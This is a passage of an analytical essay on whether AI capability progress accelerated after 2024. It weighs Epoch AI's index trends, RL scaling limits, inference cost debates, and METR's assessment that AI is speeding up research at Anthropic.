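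The other possibility is that progress on WeirdML did speed up, but there is too little data to show it. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. A straight line can be the best fit simply because there isn't enough data to support a more complicated one. WeirdML is a reason to doubt that the speed-up reached every kind of task, but a weak one, because it is a single short series against three longer ones.

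### A break before the first reasoning model

Epoch AI's first analysis put the break in April 2024, with an interval ending on 19 August, before o1-preview was released. If these dates are right, reasoning models can't have started the speed-up.

Part of the problem is that a bent line whose pieces have to meet cannot show a jump. If scores leap in September and then climb faster, the closest such line has to steepen months earlier to be high enough by September. Epoch AI's later fit, in which the lines don't have to meet, gives an idea of how much earlier. Its reasoning line, extended backwards at its slope of 14 points a year, crosses the other line in early February 2024. A sudden change in September could therefore easily produce a fitted bend in April.

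But reasoning training doesn't fully explain the speed-up, because models without it also started to improve faster in 2024. In the September 2026 data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024, a gain of 1.4 points in thirteen months. The record for non-reasoning models then rose by 10 points in under eleven months, reached by GPT-4.5 in February 2025, a rate of about 11 points a year. The average of 6 points a year for these models therefore combines a nearly flat year with a fast one.

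GPT-4 may have been unusually strong for its release date, which would make progress over the following year look slower than it was. Measuring from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 avoids this problem, but the rate up to April 2024 is still only about 4 points a year in the data from Epoch AI's first analysis. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, so the figure of 11 points a year is rough, but it is still closer to the 14 points a year of reasoning models than to the earlier pace.

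METR's results from the original tasks follow a similar pattern. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo had one of 6.6 minutes in April 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI classes as a non-reasoning model, reached 19 minutes in June 2024. An updated version reached 30 minutes that October, compared with 22 for o1-preview, though the intervals for the last two overlap widely, so their order could be wrong. The large gain to 19 minutes came before OpenAI's reasoning models.

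If progress in ordinary models had already sped up by the spring of 2024, the WeirdML series, which starts about a year before o1-preview, includes only a few months of slow progress.

Epoch AI itself warns that "reasoning" is hard to separate from other changes, since inference compute and RL grew over the same few months. Of these changes, more RL is the most likely to have helped models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not need to produce a long chain of steps before answering. This is a guess, since developers say little about how much RL they used to train models of that period. Better training data could have had a similar effect.

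Epoch AI defined the category even more loosely in its later fit. Up to the release of GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, it counted seven named models as reasoning models and all others as non-reasoning. It counted every later model as a reasoning model. For the past year and a half, the line for reasoning models has therefore been the line for the best models, and its slope includes everything else that developers improved in that time, from data to the amount of computation.

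The better evidence on cause comes from the few months when developers were releasing both kinds of model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a conventional model, in December 2024, and released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, less than four weeks later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used only about 18% more training computation in total than V3. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scored 139.7, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. Since the two models share most of their training, the extra reasoning training is by far the most likely cause of the 6.6-point gain.

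That is somewhat more than the 4.7-point gap between Epoch AI's two trend lines, so reasoning training can account for a jump that large. Reasoning training helped less on METR's tasks, where R1's horizon was 27 minutes and V3's was 18. That is an increase of about half a doubling, and the intervals overlap. By Epoch AI's rough conversion of 5 points to a doubling, 6.6 points should have meant about 1.3 doublings. Writing out steps may have helped more with exam-like questions than with long practical tasks, at least in these early models.

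The DeepSeek pair cannot explain the steeper slope, because comparing two models at one moment does not show how fast the next models will improve. The steeper slope seems to have begun with non-reasoning models in the spring or summer of 2024, and reasoning training then added a jump on top of it. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that there was one change in 2024 than the claim that reasoning models caused it, unless "reasoning models" is taken to include the growth of RL as a whole.

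The difference affects how long the faster rate can last. Teaching a model to write out its steps can happen only once, but developers can keep adding RL for years, as long as each addition still brings a worthwhile gain.

### How steady the rate has been since

If progress stepped up once, scores since September 2024 should follow a straight line. They did until the summer of 2026. Thirteen reasoning models set a new ECI record between o1-mini in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. All of them lie within about 2.2 points of Epoch AI's line, a gap of less than two months of progress at the current rate.

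The record rose at almost the same rate in both halves of the period. It rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. The second half would have been faster if progress had been compounding, or slower if a surge had already been fading.

However, the result depends on where the period is divided. If it is divided at the release of GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, the rates become about 13 points a year before and 18 after. GPT-5 Pro was the record-setting model that fell furthest below the line, so any stretch that starts from it looks fast. METR's assessment of Anthropic also found faster growth in the AECI after October 2025. The ECI does not clearly contradict that finding, but it provides little evidence of a general speed-up at that date.

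The next record was also close to the line. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an ECI score of 166. Epoch AI's line, which was fitted without that model, projected a score between 165 and 166 for most of September 2026. On separate indices for each field, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167.

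The first result that may not fit this view came in November 2026. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's scores, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Epoch AI's September line projected 168 for 12 November, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model, so the new score is at the very top of that range. It would also mean a rise of 8 points in about two months, compared with the two or three points the line projects.

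A second company seems to have reached the same level almost at once. Zvi writes in his newsletter (*AI #195*) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the index. Hong (2026) also places these two models at the top in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, although neither met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on real work tasks. Because two models from different companies scored about 174, a lucky run by one of them is a less likely explanation.

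A change in the measure could still have raised both. Epoch AI refits the entire index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, and Globaia notes that this can shift older scores by a few points. Epoch AI has also adopted a new statistical method, which Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Comparing a November score with a line fitted to September's data may therefore mix a real gain with a change of scale. A fair comparison would refit the whole trend to the November scores and check whether the newest models are still above it.

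If the scores turn out to be comparable, later models can test the steady-rate view. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's September line does not reach 174 until April 2027. If the record stays near 174 through the winter, that would fit an unchanged rate, with this score having come early. Several more models well above 174 before the spring would mean that the rate had changed a second time.

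## The view that the faster rate is temporary

Even if the record score on the ECI has followed a straight line since 2024, its growth may soon slow. Some forecasters think progress sped up because companies began using a resource they had barely used before and could increase much faster than their budgets. Once that resource takes up much of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does, and progress should slow towards its old pace. These forecasters expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It had not appeared by November 2026, though for much of the year the scores were too noisy to rule out that it had begun.

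### Growth from a small base

The resource is computation for reinforcement learning (RL). Until 2024, nearly all training computation went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and RL at first used very little. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* quotes a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that every company was still spending little on RL. He said that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains because RL was "a powerful new paradigm that is early on the scaling curve". Companies were already working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

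The best public figure for RL spending is Ege Erdil's estimate, written for Epoch AI, that the RL stage of DeepSeek's R1 cost about $1 million, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* concluded that much better results should follow soon, as companies raised their RL budgets by several factors of ten. Erdil predicted faster progress in 2025 partly for this reason. Because RL spending started so low, forecasters had reason to expect both the surge and its end.

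On the mathematics tests for which OpenAI and DeepSeek have published curves, each tenfold increase in RL computation raises the score by roughly the same amount. The pace of progress therefore depends on how long a company takes to achieve the next tenfold increase. OpenAI took four months to achieve one between o1 and o3.

A simple example shows why that can't go on. Its numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose RL starts at 1% of a company's training computation and grows tenfold every five months, while the total grows fivefold a year. After t months, RL's share of the total is

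share = 0.01 × 10^(t/5) / 5^(t/12)

| Month | RL computation | Total training computation | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 5 | 10 | 196 | 5% |
| 10 | 100 | 382 | 26% |
| 12 | 251 | 500 | 50% |
| 14 | 631 | 654 | 96% |

RL takes up the whole budget just after month 14. From then on, RL can grow only fivefold a year, so the next tenfold increase takes 17 months instead of five. A real company would reach the limit somewhat earlier, because pre-training also uses part of the budget.

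The example also gives a rough idea of how large the slowdown would be. Epoch AI's trend lines rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. If the growth of RL computation accounts for the whole 8-point difference, then RL growing 3.4 times more slowly would reduce its contribution to a little over 2 points a year. Progress would slow to about 8 points a year, which is still slightly faster than before.

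The date is much harder to estimate because it depends on a starting share that companies keep secret. If RL starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, it reaches the limit after 21 months, and if it starts at 10%, after seven. The few published figures cover an even wider range. Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage of R1 cost about 20% as much as pre-training its base model, compared with less than 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The last two models were first trained on worked solutions written by other reasoning models, so their figures are weak evidence of what o1 or o3 needed. The growth rate matters just as much. If RL grows tenfold every eight months instead of every five, it takes two and a half years to fill the budget.

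### Two forecasts of a slowdown

In May 2025 Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, used this reasoning to estimate how much room RL had left to grow. R1's RL stage had taken about 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs had taken more than 10^26. He thought o1 and o3 might have used more than R1, but that the gap to the largest runs was probably less than a factor of a thousand. If companies kept multiplying the computation used for RL by ten every few months, they would close the gap in perhaps a year. RL computation would then grow only as fast as training computation as a whole, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

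You was careful about that last step. RL might stall sooner, because it needs many hard problems with checkable answers, and because the experiments to find a good training recipe could cost more than the final run. Or progress might stay fast after the growth in computation slowed, if most of the gains so far had come from better data and algorithms. TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) left these conditions out of its headline, and the forecast became better known without them.

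The February 2026 forum post on METR's January 2026 update made a similar forecast for time horizons. Its author estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and thought RL probably couldn't keep growing at its current pace for much more than another year. The author's best guess was that growth would slow during 2026 and be back to one doubling every seven months in 2027.

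Even on this forecast, the surge would leave a lasting gain. In two years, a horizon that doubles every three and a half months doubles almost seven times, while one that doubles every seven months doubles half as many times. The surge would therefore leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied, a length that trend would have reached two years later. On a chart covering a decade, the surge would look like a jump to a higher level, spread over two years. The author also allowed that AI systems might by then speed up research enough to prevent the slowdown.

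### Ord's argument from cost

You's forecast is about how fast RL can grow. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL was also a poor use of computation, and that companies had been able to ignore this only because they were using so little RL.

Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show how scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rise with more RL training and with more inference compute. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%, about half as much. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this fairly well, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL training grew 10,000-fold. As a rule of thumb, ten times as much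 RL training gives the same improvement as letting the model think for three times as long.

Increasing RL was still good value at first. The next table sets the cost of pre-training at 100 and shows how each tenfold increase in RL changes the total cost of training. If Ord's rule holds, each increase brings the same improvement.

| RL cost rises from | Total training cost rises from | Total multiplied by |
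|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 101 to 110 | 1.1 |
| 10 to 100 | 110 to 200 | 1.8 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 200 to 1,100 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,100 to 10,100 | 9.2 |

Scaling up RL stops being cheap once it costs as much as pre-training. A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4, from July 2025, suggested that xAI had reached this point, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from it. He estimated that companies had increased the amount of RL about a million-fold since they began, while at most doubling the cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply the cost by about a million. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5, from a further tenfold increase in RL, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

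Companies could still increase inference compute, but Ord thought this a worse kind of progress. A company pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for inference on every task. He had found earlier that when RL turned a base model into a reasoning model, most of the improvement came from the model's ability to make good use of much longer chains of steps, about 30 times longer in his example. Users had to pay for these longer chains each time they used the model.

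The table's arithmetic is hard to dispute. The weak part of the case is Ord's estimate of how much RL it takes to match the gain from a given amount of inference. He read it off a few charts from a single company, which covered one kind of test and had the numbers removed from the horizontal axis.

### Whether the cost of inference lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (16 February 2026) accepted much of Ord's account, including that RL helps largely by letting models use longer outputs productively, and that extra inference is often better value than extra RL on tasks a model can already do. It disagreed with Ord about how long the inference cost lasts and how poor the returns to RL are.

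The cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. On FrontierMath, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens (words or pieces of words) to reach roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI put the general trend at very roughly five- to tenfold a year, thanks to smaller models, shorter chains of steps and better hardware. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. At fivefold a year, the same drop would take nearly three years.

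Epoch AI cautioned that the true fall in cost may be slower than it appears on benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. It added that there may be a size below which no model can work well on long tasks.

Epoch AI pointed to an experiment on the returns to RL in which one method had more than twice the slope of another. The experiment used far less computation than o1 or o3, so the result may not hold at their scale. But Ord's conclusion is very sensitive to the slope. If better methods doubled the slope, the 10,000-fold increase in his AIME example would shrink to 100-fold. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient at the time of o1, when RL made up so little of the total cost.

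Each new model may attempt more expensive tasks, so the best models could become less affordable even as every older ability gets cheaper. This would happen if the cost of the hardest feasible tasks rose faster than prices fell. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found the same rapid fall in the price of a given level of performance, but also found that much of the progress at the top had required more costly models.

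Whether that is a problem depends on why the hardest tasks cost more. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026) compared a model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $10. If its successor does a ten-hour task for $100, spending per task has risen tenfold, but the model still costs a tenth as much as the person, so cost doesn't prevent another such step. If the successor needs $800 for the ten-hour task, it costs 80% as much as the person, and another such step would make it more expensive than hiring someone. Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first kind. However, his charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show which kind was more common.

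Ord replied that in METR's tests, some models' time horizons at first grow much faster than spending, which supports Greenblatt's case. But most of the OpenAI models Ord looked at have cost curves that cross, so the newer model is not always cheaper for a task of a given length. The cost per hour of work can also rise from one model to the next, even when each is measured at its most efficient point. Greenblatt answered that the curves come from cutting agents off partway through, which makes them look worse on a small budget than they would if told to work within it. Ord accepted that the curves do not show the best a model could do for the money. Neither had the data to show whether models' costs were rising relative to people's.

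The dispute affects how to read the trend since 2024, because benchmark records usually leave out price. If developers keep the ECI rising at a steady rate by spending more on every task, it will not show the slowdown that Ord had in mind until that spending becomes impossible. A fairer test would compare the best score available each year for a fixed sum.

### The record up to November 2026

The best score on the ECI rose from 147.1 in April 2025, just before You published his analysis, to 161.7 in April 2026. That 14.6-point rise in a year is at least as fast as the trend since September 2024, so TechRepublic's headline, taken literally, was wrong.

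You's own reasoning puts the slowdown a little later. RL can grow at full speed until it reaches its limit, so scores need not slow beforehand, and in the worked example nothing slows before month 14. If RL reached its limit about a year after his analysis, the slowdown would appear in scores from the middle of 2026 onwards.

A few flat months in those scores are weak evidence of a slowdown. Between late April and 1 September the record rose by only 0.8 points, when the trend implied about 5. Two days later OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 and brought the record back to the trend. A similar lull occurred a year earlier, when the record rose by 0.3 points between August and October 2025. Gemini 3 Pro then raised it by nearly 3 in November.

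At the illustrative slow pace of 8 points a year, the record would have risen from 161.7 in April to about 165 in early September and 166 in mid-November. September's actual score of 166 fits that pace almost as well as it fits the faster trend. Only November's scores of about 174 are clearly too high for it, and they are hard to compare with earlier scores because Epoch AI changed the index. The data up to November therefore show no sign of a slowdown, but the evidence against one that began in the spring depends heavily on two very recent models.

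METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives 16 hours as the limit of reliable measurement, and the best models have been at or beyond that limit since the spring, so time horizons can't settle the question. The forum post's forecast was about this measure, which makes its prediction for 2026 nearly untestable, and its prediction for 2027 can't be checked yet. Ord's prediction can't be checked yet either, because he said in an online discussion in 2026 that he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026. He thought companies could scale up RL about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and tenfold again after that.

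### What a missed date would refute

Companies cannot spend more on RL than their budgets allow, however well their models score. If the predicted slowdown does not arrive on time, there are two possible explanations. Companies may not have reached the limit yet, because they started with less RL computation or scaled it more slowly than forecasters assumed, in which case only the date was wrong. Or they may have reached the limit and kept improving at the faster rate, in which case growth in RL computation was never the main source of the extra speed, and the argument fails.

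OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish RL's share of their training, which would settle which of these is true. xAI and DeepSeek provide a rough test. If xAI's chart was accurate, its RL training was as large as its pre-training by July 2025. Over the following year, xAI's best ECI score rose by 7 points, from 146.9 for Grok 4 to 153.9 for Grok 4.5, while OpenAI's rose by 14. DeepSeek's RL stage for R1 already cost a fifth as much as pre-training in January 2025, and its best score rose by 14.6 points over the next eighteen months, or just under 10 a year.

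Both companies improved at about the pace that the surge view predicts for a company near the limit. This is some evidence for the view, but companies can fall behind the leaders for many other reasons, including money, staff and access to chips, and xAI's chart came from a product launch. It would be much more informative if one of the three leading companies disclosed that its RL had reached the same point and whether its progress then slowed.

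Other evidence makes it likely that RL caused at least part of the speed-up. Epoch AI notes that it found faster progress mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where companies had focused their RL. This doesn't show whether the gains came from using more computation or from using it better.

METR's assessment of Anthropic provides more direct evidence. The company's rate of progress roughly doubled after October 2025, and METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. This is evidence against the surge view, which implied that the rate would hold or fall. RL could still have contributed, because a company can move computation from pre-training to RL without changing the growth of the total, but METR thinks help from AI accounts for most of the gain.

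METR found no sign that algorithms, computation or data would seriously hold back progress in the next twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR's understanding of possible limits changed several times during the assessment, and it has no confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, as Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without people). METR also raises a possibility that would weaken the surge view. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and if so, there is no reason to expect a return to that rate.

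### New methods in place of exhausted ones

A common reply to the surge view is that every method eventually stops producing gains, but companies have so far found another in time. RL is an example, since by Ord's account it allowed progress to continue after the gains from ever larger pre-training runs had stalled. Companies have also kept finding better ways to use RL. In its answer to Ord, Epoch AI says that much of the work since o3 has gone into better and more varied training tasks, and into subjects other than mathematics and coding, where RL had hardly been used.

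The forum post predicts a slowdown but offers a further argument for this reply. The surge added about two years of progress without faster growth in computing costs. This suggests that progress depends less on computation than people had believed, because companies can discover methods that achieve a great deal with a small fraction of the budget. If they found such methods once, they may find more.

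Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, may be a second case. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic based this on interviews with the people involved. It kept the details of the advance secret but told external reviewers more. If the explanation is right, researchers found a new idea at about the time gains from RL were supposed to be running out.

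Mythos also cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic may have increased its training computation by an unusually large amount for this one model. That would bring forward gains that were due later, and Anthropic could not keep increasing computation at that rate. The surge view would then apply to Mythos too, as a second burst with the same kind of limit.

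If older methods support only about 8 points a year once RL has filled the budget, as in the worked example, companies need new methods to add another 6 points a year to hold the rate at 14. DeepSeek gained 6.6 points when it turned V3 into R1, so the faster rate could last if companies found roughly one advance as valuable as reasoning training every year. They have found two in two years, if Mythos counts as one, but that record is too short to rely on, and nobody can say what the next advance would be. Still, companies have far more money and computation to search for new methods than they had in 2024, and they may need fewer people for the search if AI systems can do part of the work.

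## The view that AI is now speeding up its own development

AI systems already do part of the search for new methods at Anthropic, and METR thinks this has become the main reason the company's models are improving faster. In this view, better models help researchers write code and run more experiments, so the researchers find improvements sooner and the next models are better again. If AI makes research twice as fast and its help then stays at that level, progress settles at a higher rate. Progress keeps accelerating only if each new model adds enough further help to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

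The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period begins about a month before the 2024 speed-up found in Epoch AI's first analysis, so METR is describing a second speed-up on top of that one.

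There is a fairly good case that progress has sped up, though the estimated size of the increase depends heavily on which models are included. The case that AI caused it is weaker, because it relies on METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic mostly kept out of the public version.

### What METR could see

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and met often with the two researchers there whom METR considered best informed about measuring acceleration. Zvi quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computation used in training, efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning, headcount, code output,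 spending on AI agents and internal surveys.

Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests for data and kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

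METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work.

The scores for unreleased models were especially valuable because outside trend lines include only released models and so can show a change of rate months late. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. METR also knew when most Anthropic employees had gained access to each model, so it could put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

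The result surprised METR, which explains at the start of the assessment (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) why it would not have expected a marked acceleration. Research gives diminishing returns and depends on growing computation, so a much faster pace would probably need a large increase in something else. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Because the finding went against the investigators' expectations, it is less likely to be the product of wishful analysis. Most of those who worked on the project, but not all, accepted the figure of about two.

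### The benchmark estimate

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own index, the AECI. The scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Brinsa points out that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not uncertainty from the choice of models in the fit. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks. When METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

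This assumption matters because Anthropic's best models now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which leaves few results to show how far apart the hardest tasks are in difficulty. The harder the analysis rates those tasks relative to the rest, the more points a model gains for solving them, and the faster recent progress looks. More hard benchmarks would reduce the problem, but they are difficult to build. When METR tested public models two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

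| Estimate | Rate since October 2025 compared with the rate before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A rate of 1.1 would mean only about five extra weeks of progress in a year, and a rate of 2.9 would mean almost two extra years. The benchmarks therefore show that some speed-up is likely, but not that the rate doubled. METR also based its overall judgement on other evidence from inside the company, much of which readers cannot see.

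The newest models raise the estimate. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (a company's description of a new model and its safety tests). Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it added models that Anthropic had not yet released. These models also make a lasting change more plausible, because scores kept rising faster than the old pace after Claude Mythos Preview. From the public models alone, as Zvi says, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept to their old pace.

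METR lists reasons it might still be wrong in either direction. The speed-up could be smaller than it looks if Anthropic's models have improved more on the benchmarks than at other work, or if the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could be larger because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and because AECI scores have sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

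### Why other companies' models lower the estimate

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations, that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

A small error in the earlier scores could account for the whole difference. Suppose, with invented numbers on a scale like the ECI's, that Anthropic's best score rose from 140 to 160 in the two years before October 2025 and then to 179 in the following year. The rates are 10 and 19 points a year, a ratio of 1.9. If the models from around October 2025 should have scored 163, the earlier rate rises to 11.5, the later one falls to 16, and the ratio drops to 1.4. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, mention this possibility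 among METR's own caveats. If the earlier scores do contain such an error, 1.4 is closer to the truth.

The other explanation is that OpenAI and Google tuned their models to well-known benchmarks more than Anthropic did. If so, their 2025 scores overstate what those models could do, and a trend that includes them starts too high in October 2025 and understates the growth after that. Anthropic's own models would then be the better guide, and 1.9 would be closer to the truth, at least for Anthropic.

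New tests could help separate the two explanations. If Anthropic's 2025 models compared better with rival models on tasks written after all of them were trained, the rival companies had probably tuned their models more. If Anthropic's old models scored higher when someone reran the original benchmarks more carefully, the original scores were too low.

Anthropic may also have been behind in 2025 and caught up. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro set records on Epoch AI's index that autumn, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record in June 2026. A company that goes from second or third place to first must improve faster than the leaders for a while, even if the best score in the industry keeps rising steadily. It can do so partly by adopting methods that others have already shown to work. This explanation fits METR's own concern that Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually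 slow, and Anthropic could have caught up this way without any help from AI.

Splitting the public ECI record in the same month also gives a ratio of about 1.4, but splitting it two months earlier gives no speed-up, so the agreement is weak support for METR's figure. For the industry as a whole, the public data up to the summer of 2026 are consistent with anything from no second speed-up to one of about 40%.

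### What METR thinks caused the faster rate

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation, an obvious explanation for the faster progress, is not the cause. Anthropic was already increasing its training computation before October 2025, so the earlier rate of progress already reflects that growth. Training computation could explain a higher rate only if it had started growing faster, and METR saw the company's figures and found that it had not.

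METR's full analysis divided the gains between computation, data and algorithms, according to a METR post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). With faster growth in training computation ruled out, the gains probably came from better methods and better data. But people could have made these improvements without much help from AI, for example if the company hired more researchers, so ruling out computation doesn't show whether people or AI were responsible.

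METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

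The figure of 80% applies to the increase in the rate, so it does not mean that AI does 80% of the research. If progress is R times as fast as before and AI caused a share a of the increase, then without AI's contribution progress would have been this many times as fast:

rate without AI's contribution = 1 + (1 − a)(R − 1)

Dividing R by this number gives the factor by which AI speeds up the work. The table applies the formula to METR's central figure and both ends of its range. It also includes a share of 50%, because METR is more confident that AI caused a majority of the increase than that it caused 80%.

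| Overall rate | AI's share of the increase | Rate without AI's contribution | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 80% | 1.06 times | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 50% | 1.5 times | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 80% | 1.2 times | 1.7 |
| 3 times | 80% | 1.4 times | 2.1 |

METR's guesses are therefore compatible with either a modest or a very large effect of AI. All the factors are relative to a period when Anthropic's researchers already used AI for some of their work, so the benefit compared with using no AI would be somewhat larger.

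METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. Hiring may be one cause and human research another, since Anthropic credited human research with the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview. METR thinks AI was responsible for most of the speed-up by October 2026.

This change of cause is hard to reconcile with a single straight line since October 2025. If the other causes had kept contributing at their initial rate, AI's growing help should have pushed the overall rate up during the year. The straight line would then average a slower start and a faster finish, and METR's remark that some growth rates have recently risen again hints at this. Alternatively, the other causes may have faded as AI's help grew, keeping the total about the same. On the surge view, they would fade like this after a one-off advance. The material Anthropic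 removed includes the estimates that would show which of these happened.

AI has so far helped mostly as an assistant. METR understood that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early results suggesting that such contributions could come soon. Compounding depends heavily on whether they do, because as long as people have to choose the experiments and judge the results, their time limits how much each better model can add. METR sees a significant risk that progress will speed up further, because it found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent this, but that is much weaker evidence than a measured increase would be.

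### What staff reported

Anthropic's employees believe AI helps them far more than METR's estimate suggests. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR gave these answers very little weight. Staff voted with emoji reactions and probably thought about the question only briefly. In a review published in May 2026, METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, question wording and coarse answer choices, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate such effects. A more formal Anthropic survey of 130 employees in March gave a median estimate of 4 times the output with Mythos Preview, and the company thought even that was somewhat too high, according to The Decoder.

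Even an accurate answer of 12 would be compatible with a company that progresses only twice as fast. A researcher who writes an experiment in ten minutes instead of two hours may still wait a week for the training run. If staff work takes up a fraction f of the time needed for an improvement, and AI makes that work s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

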